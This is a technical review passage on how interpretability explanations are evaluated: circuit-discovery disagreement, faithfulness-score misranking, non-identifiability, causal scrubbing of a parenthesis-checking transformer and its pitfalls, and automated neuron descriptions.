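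The contradiction between early and late layers has the same weakness. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections lead to the same claim, which, given the counts, must be "early layers, distributed". These circuits account for 87% of the analyses behind that claim. The "late layers, sparse" claims come from very small circuits. An analyst who lists the ten most important connections and one who lists 10,000 could point to different layers without either being wrong.

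To avoid this problem, Mahale also reports a comparison that removes the size term from the claim and includes only circuits of equal size. Two analyses still identify different layers in 27.1% of pairs, which is above the 20% threshold. This is the most useful number in the study, but it is an average over circuits of all sizes. Pairs of very large circuits never differ in this way, and they make up about 40% of the equal-sized pairs. Without them, the rate is about 45%.

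Circuit discovery does find something, since discovered circuits disagree with each other less often than random circuits of the same size. Mahale drew random sets of connections with the same sizes as the discovered circuits and ran them through the same program. With all sizes pooled, the random circuits had the lower disagreement rate, 67.7% against 73.2%. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model, so it always gives the same claim. At fixed size, the rate is 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. These two rates include the size term, which the pooled rates leave out.

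Agreeing on one part of the method wouldn't help much. If every analyst used the same evaluation metric, the most influential of the seven choices, the overall disagreement would fall from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing the random seed barely changes the disagreement, so it doesn't come from which prompts an analyst happened to sample, and collecting more prompts of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

### A rule for regulators

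Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether such evidence is fit to file. An analyst declares a range of defensible analyses, runs them, and finds the most common claim. The evidence is "filable" at a tolerance α if that claim's share, π*, satisfies

π* ≥ 1 − α.

At a tolerance of 20%, for example, at least 80% of analyses have to agree. The IOI evidence reaches 41.1% agreement, so it fails at all three tolerances Mahale set in advance (5%, 10% and 20%). A much vaguer claim, written for a person affected by the system's decision and with only two possible versions, reaches 72.9% and also fails at all three.

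The rule is attractive because a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. That is also its main limitation, since analysts can agree on something false. The large random circuits in Mahale's comparison agree perfectly, so they could be filed at any tolerance. The result also depends on which options the range includes. Mahale requires a citation for each option, which would stop a company from inventing convenient ones, but the company could still leave out published methods that disagree. The test therefore gives good reason to reject claims that fail it but only weak evidence for those that pass.

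Mahale's numbers cover one small model and one task, and a larger model could be more or less stable. Mahale had registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested whether analysts who find different circuits can choose between them by picking the one with the best faithfulness score. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit could score better just by keeping more of the model.

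For each circuit, they measured two things. F is faithfulness, the negative of the average KL divergence, on one set of prompts. Q is the percentage of answers on a separate set of prompts that match the full model's, always measured with resample ablation. (On greater-than, Q instead counts how often the circuit gives a valid year.) A pair of circuits B and W is misranked if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

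In other words, B reproduces the model's behaviour better, but W gets the higher score.

Geng and colleagues first made candidates by hand, taking published circuits and swapping some of their parts for random parts from elsewhere in the model. The 53.4% misranking rate for greater-than with zero ablation comes from these edited circuits. In the misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. In one comparison, they replaced half of the published circuit's connections at random, 30 times. The published circuit gave a valid year 99.7% of the time, and the damaged ones averaged 55.7%. Under zero ablation, 26 of the 30 damaged circuits still scored above the original.

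Zero ablation can be more reliable than mean ablation. On IOI, it misranked the published circuit against edited versions in only 3.9% of comparisons, compared with 33.9% for mean ablation.

Geng and colleagues then looked at circuits that four discovery algorithms had produced on four tasks in pretrained language models. Here they used resample ablation for both F and Q. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the algorithm. Replacing KL divergence with a logit difference or a probability difference gave similar rates.

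Most of the losses behind those percentages were small, with a median of 0.67 percentage points. Q comes from 100 prompts, each tested with three different corrupted inputs, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more.

Q is also an average, and it misses some differences between a circuit and the model. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 99% and a circuit gives it 51%. Q counts this as full agreement, but KL divergence penalizes the difference, which is better for many purposes. A hundred prompts will also miss most rare failures, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. So a slight disagreement between F and Q shows only that two reasonable averages rank nearly tied circuits differently. The greater-than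 result is much harder to dismiss, because no sensible standard would rank a circuit that fails almost half the time above one that almost never does. It shows that a zero-ablation score is a bad way to choose a circuit, at least on that task.

### Restoring the missing context

Geng and colleagues attribute the contradictory circuits to context distortion. Replacing signals can affect two circuits differently, and the one it disrupts less gets the higher score.

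To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the discovery algorithms' outputs. The score had misranked each pair on two separate sets of prompts, and the two circuits' Q values differed by at least half a point. Half of the pairs came from pretrained language models and half from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known mechanisms. For each pair, they put some of the full model's original signals back into the connections outside the circuits and recomputed the scores. They tried up to 50 selections of signals per pair, looking for one that made the score rank the better circuit higher, and checked any success on unseen prompts.

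They succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. The circuits hadn't changed, so the signals around them must have affected the ranking.

It is less clear how much the replaced signals explain. With 50 attempts, a search might overturn almost any close ranking, including a correct one. The check on unseen prompts shows that the reversals didn't depend on particular sentences, but it doesn't rule out this possibility. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, so we can't compare the 96% with how often the same search would turn a right preference into a wrong one. They present restoration as a diagnosis, not a better score, because the restored signals may give a circuit information that it couldn't compute itself.

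### Thousands of explanations with perfect scores

Several explanations can fit the same network perfectly, a problem called non-identifiability that a better score would not solve. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation.

One network computed XOR, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are only four possible input pairs, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so an explanation that gets all four right has perfect accuracy both on average and in the worst case.

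Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that reproduced the function without error. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found about 536 per circuit on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a network small enough to draw by hand. A function can have more than one algorithm. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same answers on all four inputs, but their intermediate steps are different.

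They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could be carrying it out. To pass this test, the output has to change as the algorithm predicts when the experimenter intervenes on an internal value. Even so, 159 explanations passed, and larger networks had far more.

Testing every input would expose a bad input hidden in an average, but this problem remained after Méloux and colleagues had covered every input. Researchers need additional criteria to choose between the remaining explanations, and they haven't agreed on any. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) list the lack of a precise notion of a valid interpretation as one of the field's two key challenges. They approach it by asking when two models share an interpretation.

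Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that does this well. But having 45,543 candidates is a serious problem for anyone claiming to know what the network's algorithm is. It is less clear how far the result applies to language models, where nobody can enumerate all the explanations. A language model has many more parts that could be combined into an explanation, but also many more inputs and intermediate values that an explanation would have to match.

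### Different circuits, same computation?

All these results can be read more optimistically. A model may have several routes for the same information, and a discovery algorithm may keep different routes on different runs. The circuits would then look different but carry out the same computation.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found this pattern in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from an earlier repetition of the same sequence. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture, and ran the discovery algorithm three times on each of these five sets in each model, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections. But the connections that seemed specific to one band also helped on the others, and the connections that most bands shared were enough for at least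 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits that performed the same task.

They call this phantom specialization. The algorithm removes connections one at a time, and when either of two connections can do the other's job, a small difference in the data may determine which one it keeps.

Finding no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task where one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer". Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the same discovery and comparison methods detected the difference. The copying result is still limited, because the transfer test could have missed advantages smaller than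 about 1 to 3 percentage points and did not test for specialization inside a component or at particular token positions.

If Mahale's circuits are also interchangeable, the disagreement between them matters much less. Mahale therefore checked whether pairs of circuits get the same sentences right. They agreed on 60.3% of verdicts, but two circuits that are each right most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

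κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so you can predict almost nothing about which sentences one circuit gets right from which ones another gets right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

This conclusion is premature for the small circuits. Accuracy at the low end was about 51%, which is what guessing between the two names would give, and two circuits that are practically guessing will have a kappa near zero wherever they came from. Geng and colleagues' version of the published IOI circuit has 963 connections, so it isn't surprising that 10 can't do the task. Mahale selected about half of the circuits by comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, and a circuit can score well on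 that without being able to do the task alone. Mahale also used discovery methods that rank connections by estimated importance, which Bayat Makou and colleagues had avoided because such methods can return disconnected pieces. On their copying task, in the larger models, one such method recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while theirs recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size.

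The large circuits are better evidence for Mahale's claim. As circuits grow, accuracy rises to 95% while kappa stays below 0.05, so the large circuits do the task but fail on different sentences.

That is compatible with what Bayat Makou and colleagues found, because they mainly compared how accurate circuits were on each kind of input, and two equally accurate circuits can make different mistakes. Circuits like these may well share the main computation, and it might not matter which one an analyst uses to describe how GPT-2 usually picks a name. But the full model gets more than 99% of IOI sentences right, so most of the circuits' errors are ones the model doesn't make, and an analyst would expect failures on different sentences depending on which circuit they used.

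## Causal scrubbing of a parenthesis checker

Circuit scores measure whether a set of parts is enough to reproduce a model's behaviour, but they don't test descriptions of what each part does. Wang and colleagues described some of GPT-2's heads as detecting duplicate names, but their circuit would have scored the same 87% under any other description. Causal scrubbing also scores the description. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, introduced the method in 2022 and tried it on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced.

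### Swapping what should be interchangeable

Any description of a component implies that some changes to the network should make no difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives the example of a component that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If it does only that, replacing its output on one even number with its output on another should not change the network's output.

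*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) starts with a toy network that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D checks whether either condition holds. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), an experimenter can replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Under the same hypothesis, a fourth component, C, doesn't matter, so its output can come from any input.

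Causal scrubbing makes every kind of swap that the hypothesis allows, all at once:

1. Pick a random reference input and note its correct answer.
2. For each component that supposedly informs the output, pick a random input on which the claimed information has the same value as on the reference input.
3. If the hypothesis also says where that component gets its information, repeat step 2 one level down, now matching the input just picked.
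4. Give the components that supposedly don't matter their outputs on unrelated random inputs.
5. Compute the network's loss against the reference input's correct answer.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many repetitions, and it should equal the model's ordinary loss if the hypothesis is right. A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, so a vague one is easier to satisfy.

### One sequence, step by step

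The parenthesis checker has three layers with two attention heads each. It classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Its training data mixed random sequences with adversarial ones, but Chan and colleagues tested their explanation only on random sequences, where the model is right 99.99% of the time. They did this mostly to make their work easier, since the model performs poorly on the adversarial ones. The scores therefore don't cover the inputs on which the model is most likely to fail.

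According to the hypothesis, the model reads from right to left and tracks the nesting depth, which goes up by one at each ")" and down by one at each "(". It then applies two tests. The count test asks whether the depth returns to zero, which means that there are equally many opening and closing parentheses. The horizon test asks whether the depth ever goes below zero. A sequence is balanced if it passes both. (The real model seems to track the proportion of opening parentheses instead of a running depth, but this contains the same information.)

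The first version of the hypothesis assigned the count test to heads 1.0 and 2.0 and the horizon test to head 2.1. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. Under this hypothesis, no other part of the model directly affected the output.

Suppose the reference sequence is "(()())", which is balanced. The scrubbed model could then run on these four sequences:

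| Part of the model | What must match the reference | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | Passes the count test |() |
| Head 2.0 | Passes the count test | )(() |
| Head 2.1 | Passes the horizon test |)) |
| Everything else | Nothing | ((()( |

If the hypothesis is true, the model should still answer "balanced", even though three of the four replacements are unbalanced.

The second replacement is likely to cause trouble. The sequence ")(()" has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but it can't be balanced because it starts with a closing one. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also detect this, so head 2.0 would send evidence that the sequence is unbalanced. Over 2,000 scrubbed runs, the loss was 1.31 on balanced reference sequences and 0.25 on unbalanced ones.

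Chan and colleagues then changed the claim about these two heads to "equal numbers, and starts with an opening parenthesis". This ruled out the bad swap, and the losses fell to 0.65 and 0.18. The overall share of loss recovered rose from 88% to 93%.

They then added detail to the hypothesis. Under the full hypothesis, head 0.0 computes the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 use its result at the first parenthesis. Head 2.1 checks the horizon test at every position, so the procedure draws a separate replacement for each position in that head's input. One run can combine 51 different inputs, and a single position that wrongly signals a failure can flip the answer. The full hypothesis recovered 72%.

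### What does 72% mean?

For a yes-or-no classifier like this one, the loss on a sequence is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. To get a baseline, Chan and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that they compared each of the model's answers with the label of a random sequence. They defined

loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − model's loss) / shuffled-label loss.

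The model's loss is 0.0003, the shuffled-label loss is 4.30, and the scrubbed loss for the full hypothesis is 1.22. The hypothesis therefore recovers 72% of the difference between the shuffled-label loss and the model's loss (1 − 1.2197/4.30).

But only 26% of the sequences are balanced. A program that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

−(0.26 × log 0.26 + 0.74 × log 0.74) = 0.573.

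On the same formula, a program that uses no information about parentheses scores 1 − 0.5727/4.30, or 87%, which is 15 percentage points higher than the full hypothesis.

The last column of this table rescales the results so that the constant guess scores zero.

| | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0003 | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| First version | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
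| With the opening-parenthesis check | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Details added for heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| Details added for head 2.1 | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| All details | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 61% | 0% | −651% |

The opening-parenthesis check was a real improvement because the difference between 88% and 93% is large on the new scale, though it looks small on the original one.

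The Redwood researchers acknowledged after publication that they should probably have included the constant guess. They still considered the 72% result meaningful because the scrubbed model keeps the original's extreme confidence, and the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. They expected a simple correction to the scrubbed model's confidence to make it much better than a constant guess. They had chosen the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses, and this model wouldn't produce a calibrated guess.

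The published accuracy allows a rough check of this answer. The scrubbed model gets 18% of sequences wrong, and if its loss on the others is close to zero, its loss on each error averages about 6.8. That is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 1 in 900. If it instead gave every answer a confidence of 82%, matching its accuracy, its loss would be 0.47, slightly better than 0.573. A correction that used the differences in confidence between sequences might do better. So the full hypothesis captures something about the model, but probably much less than one would expect from "72%". One response in the discussion was that nobody else should be expected to care about scores worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification, which seems fair.

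A control experiment also shows that most of a claim's score can come from the rest of the hypothesis. The claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their count information from head 0.0 recovered 88%. When Chan and colleagues replaced head 0.0's output on those paths with its output on a random sequence, the score was still 84%, so the specific claim about head 0.0 added only four percentage points.

Swapping head 2.1's input separately at each position had recovered 77%. Another experiment split that input further, into terms from different components. This should have made the test harder, but the score rose to 84%. Some positions carry signs of imbalance even when they pass the horizon test, and drawing the terms from different sequences sometimes removed these signs. The researchers did not accept the higher score as support for the more detailed claim.

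The scores were more useful for comparing versions of a hypothesis. In its second test, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* examined the heads that continue repeated text in a two-layer language model. The standard two-head explanation scored 35%. The score rose to 86% when the hypothesis let the second head match three tokens in a row instead of one and included other changes.

### False hypotheses that recover everything

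Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested causal scrubbing on small hand-built programs, so they knew the correct interpretations. The method often worked. For a program that added four digits in a fixed order, they tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the scrubbed loss rose as the claimed order got further from the real one.

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two descriptions of a component that always give the same result. For example, if a component checks whether 1/a < 1/b for positive numbers, the hypothesis that it checks whether a > b gets a perfect score. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that causal scrubbing uses the proposed algorithm only to choose which inputs to swap and never intervenes on the algorithm itself.

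A worse problem is that a false hypothesis can still recover 100% of the loss. In the first of two examples, the task is to compute the XOR of two bits, but the model does this badly and returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that only the second bit matters, when in fact only the first does. Causal scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random.

| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
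|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The mean error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing. Scrubbing made the model worse on two inputs and better on the other two, and the changes cancelled out.

This model does no better than chance, so there isn't really any performance to explain. The second example avoids that objection. The input is a list of numbers whose last element is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the task is to add them all up. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis says that the last element doesn't matter, and causal scrubbing replaces it at random:

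| True last element | Replacement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

Each case has a probability of 25%, so the mean error is still 2. Shuffled labels give an error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers the whole gap between 6 and 2. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* notes that this kind of cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly, because a wrong swap can then improve its answers more. The parenthesis checker is almost perfect on the tested data, so swaps could hardly have improved it.

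A false hypothesis can even make a model look better than it is. In an example from the Redwood researchers, a model has to guess one bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute. Half the questions are easy, with 2 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The other half are hard, with 10 points for a right answer and −20 for a wrong one. Answering "I don't know" scores zero. The model guesses on easy questions and declines to answer hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points per question.

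Suppose someone claims that the model can answer the hard questions correctly. Under this hypothesis, the experimenter may replace a hard question with an easy one for which the model's output happens to be the right answer to the hard one. Half of the replacements are of this kind, so hard questions now score 5 points on average. The overall average rises to about 2.6, more than ten times the real model's score, because the replacements allowed by the hypothesis supply the right answers.

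### Should the test use an average at all?

The Redwood researchers knew they could have compared the scrubbed model's outputs with the original's, but they preferred to compare expected loss. People often want to explain average behaviour, such as a model's good performance on a validation set, hoping to predict whether the model will do well on new data. If part of a model's behaviour is noise, an explanation that matches every output must also explain the noise. In the extreme case, it would have to explain everything a randomly initialized network does, although such a network does nothing interesting.

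Trained networks have noise too. When several features share the same neurons, one feature can add random errors to another. An explanation that identifies the useful computation but not the exact pattern of these errors would score badly on KL divergence, even if it correctly predicts how the mechanism will generalize.

Critics in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* replied that noise that is harmless on one dataset may matter on another. A mechanism with no net effect on the test data might be essential on other data, or it might be leftover memorization that ruins the model's answers there. An explanation meant to predict behaviour on new data should include such mechanisms. This is the better argument when someone wants assurance about unfamiliar inputs, but the Redwood researchers' choice is reasonable for the narrower question of why the loss on a particular dataset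 is low.

Several people proposed repairs. One was to average the absolute change in loss across inputs, so that gains and losses can't cancel. Another was to compare the outputs directly. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, suggested choosing the set of allowed swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst. He described this as letting an adversary forbid some swaps by adding detail to the hypothesis. Someone else suggested picking a single worst replacement for each group of supposedly interchangeable inputs.

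A member of Scheurer's team expected a worst-case version to catch both examples. Whether it does depends on what the adversary can choose, as working through the two examples shows:

| Test | XOR, true hypothesis | XOR, false hypothesis | Offset, true hypothesis | Offset, false hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, random swaps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average absolute change in loss | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
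| Average difference from the model's output | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average loss, adversary forbids swaps | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| Average loss, one replacement per group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Average loss, worst swap for each input | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The adversary can expose the false claim about XOR by forbidding swaps between 01 and 11, where the model is always wrong and swapping can only help. Forbidding swaps doesn't expose the false claim about the sum, because random swaps within any group leave the numbers of +1s and −1s unchanged, so the errors still cancel. Using +1 as the replacement everywhere does expose it, but no single replacement per group exposes the claim about XOR. Choosing the worst swap separately for each input exposes both.

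Scoring a hypothesis by its worst swap gives less information about how wrong it is. Even the best hypothesis about the parenthesis checker left 9% of the scrubbed answers wrong, so scoring by the worst swap would probably make every version look like a complete failure. An adversary also needs a way to combine its additions with the original hypothesis. The Redwood researchers couldn't do this when the additions and the hypothesis divided the network's computation in incompatible ways.

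Measuring changes on single inputs and comparing outputs directly are easier tests to use, and they catch both examples. Scheurer and colleagues recommended looking at individual samples, and reported that researchers at Redwood had started to do so. But these tests can miss components that cancel each other. Suppose a model computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), with a separate component for each term. An explanation that includes only one positive term matches the output on every input but leaves out the other two components. The smaller IOI circuit that nearly matched GPT-2's average also left out backup heads and heads that work against the right answer. Researchers have to intervene on components separately to find the missing ones.

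### Shlegeris's second thoughts and later use

A few months after publication, Shlegeris commented that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." They might describe explanations that were mostly right with small gaps, or ones too incomplete to be useful. He gave the scores as "numbers like 20% and 50%", well below the published 86% and 72%, and did not say how he had calculated them. He suggested using causal scrubbing to search for explanations, then judging them by a practical test, such as whether they help someone construct inputs that make the model fail.

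He also came to regret presenting the method as a test of hypotheses, and would rather have said that it computes one strong prediction of a hypothesis, which researchers can then check. A prediction can be true even if the hypothesis is false, so passing proves little. Failing is more informative, though he remained unsure how bad a middling score is. The 72% therefore seems to show that a prediction of the detailed account of the parenthesis checker was wrong, and to give only a rough idea of how wrong.

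In a later review, Shlegeris still called the metric the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin". But he thought the work had mainly contributed negative results, including mediocre scores for IOI, which helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and recommended judging techniques by their performance on practical tasks. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue that included Shlegeris, covers the wider disagreement. One participant favoured projects that compare interpretability with other methods on useful tasks.

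Shlegeris thought few people had built on causal scrubbing because it was annoying to implement and made explanations look bad. It can also be slow, since in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. One commenter listed several uses that Shlegeris had not mentioned. The commenter had checked an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic, and it held up well. Others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. Shlegeris agreed that there had been some uses. Another commenter asked whether his pessimism extended to circuits that only list the important parts, without saying what they do. Someone else replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations that humans can fully understand.

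*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) applied the idea to a network that finds cheese in mazes. It identified 11 channels, or groups of activations, that seemed to track the cheese. If these channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from another maze should do little harm as long as the cheese is in the same place. For comparison, the study also took activations from mazes with the cheese anywhere, and replaced activations in 11 other channels chosen at random.

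*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses a simpler version that takes less computation, in which a hypothesis specifies which paths through the model matter, but not what they carry. In GPT-2 small, a hypothesis with just two heads recovered 72.8% of the loss, and one with eight recovered 98.0%. The two-head result is nearly the same as the parenthesis checker's 72%, even though the two-head hypothesis explains far less about how the model works.

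*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three related tests, although some early readers had worried that it was too strict. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed it as one of two popular ways to check whether a circuit causes a behaviour.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats scores of this kind as averages over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and adds confidence intervals. For a score between 0 and 1, estimating the average to within ε with probability 1 − δ takes at most log(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs, or about 18,400 for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence. The intervals guard against mistaking a lucky sample for fidelity, but they can't detect cancellation. In the example of the sum with an offset, more runs would only bring the false hypothesis's average error closer to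 2.

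## Describing neurons in words

Causal scrubbing can test a description of a component, but someone has to write the description first. For a single neuron, researchers usually run a large collection of texts or images through the network, select those that activate the neuron most, and write down what these top-activating examples have in common. They do the same for the features of sparse autoencoders. The method is quick and often gives a neat answer, but it uses only the neuron's highest activations on one collection of inputs.

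### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the answer depends on the collection by repeating the procedure on four datasets in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model that can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as the activation of a neuron in the final layer. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, taken from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and a set of online novels.

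On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about what a song means. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top examples were sentences that began with a date and described events such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone using only one dataset would have had a convincing description and no reason to doubt it.

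Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

They also ranked sentences by random directions, or random weighted mixtures of all 768 numbers. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of these 33 sets, or 82%, compared with 80% for neurons. If the top ten sentences usually share a theme even when the direction is random, a shared theme is very weak evidence that a neuron has a particular function.

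Bolukbasi and colleagues think the illusion arises mainly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so these sentences change with the dataset. Some of the patterns probably came from the annotators, since one reported an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

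Some neurons do carry stable information about language, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find it. The researchers split each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For about 1.6% of the combinations of neuron and word, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, as activation rose in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance.

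### Scoring a description by correlation

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. To score a description, they gave it to GPT-4 and had it predict the neuron's activations on some test excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the actual activations a:

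r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²),

where ā and p̄ are the means. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means that they are no help. The test set consisted of ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random.

A description can get a perfect score on this test and still be badly wrong, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed with the description "year 2000 and 2001" for a neuron that activates only on "2000". We can extend their example so that the description also misses inputs. Suppose a collection contains a million excerpts, each with a single activation:

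| Excerpt contains | Number of excerpts | Actual activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2000" | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| "2001" | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| A price | 4,000 | 2 | 0 |
| None of these | 994,000 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the excerpts that fit the description don't activate the neuron, and the description misses 4,000 of the 5,000 excerpts that do. But the five top excerpts all contain "2000", and there is a 97.5% chance that none of the five random excerpts contains "2001" or a price, in which case the correlation is exactly 1.

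Testing on more excerpts would solve only part of the problem. Over the whole million, the correlation falls to 0.66, low enough to suggest that the description is wrong. Correcting the description to "the year 2000" raises the correlation to 0.93, although the description still misses 80% of the excerpts that activate the neuron. The prices barely affect the score because the neuron responds to them only weakly. Whether this is a flaw depends on how much the rest of the network relies on weak activations.

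### Precision, recall and causal effect

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the OpenAI descriptions, chosen from the 1,700 or so that had scored at least 0.8 (the top 0.6%). For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. The share of these that activated the neuron is the description's precision. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the description. The share that fit is the recall. They checked the sentences by hand and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

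The descriptions had an average precision of 64% and an average recall of 50%. The neuron for "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for four-digit years activated on 1959 but not on 2003. The descriptions did contain information, since they scored 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero.

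That combined measure had a correlation of −0.1 with the original GPT-4 score, so among these 300 neurons, a better score didn't mean a better description. But all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1. With so little variation, the result doesn't show that the score is useless for telling a good description from a terrible one.

The test is also strict in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero. It treats a neuron's weakest response to a word the same as its strongest. A higher threshold would probably improve recall, because the descriptions came from strong activations. Precision could only get worse, since fewer of the words that fit a description would pass.

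Even a description with perfect precision and recall would show only that the information is present in the neuron. To test whether the network uses it, Huang and colleagues used patching. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced one neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron supplied the year, the model should have answered 2001. They found no task on which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

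They then ranked the neurons for each of four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) by how well a description involving that concept had scored, and patched the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks, this had about as much effect as patching random neurons. Numbers were the one exception, and even there the effect was much smaller than when the researchers patched neurons chosen by directly measuring which ones responded to the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

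This comparison shows that the test could detect neurons with an effect, and that the descriptions mostly pointed to the wrong neurons. The directly measured neurons had an advantage, though, because the researchers chose them using the test inputs. Someone who used the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would have done about as well by picking at random.

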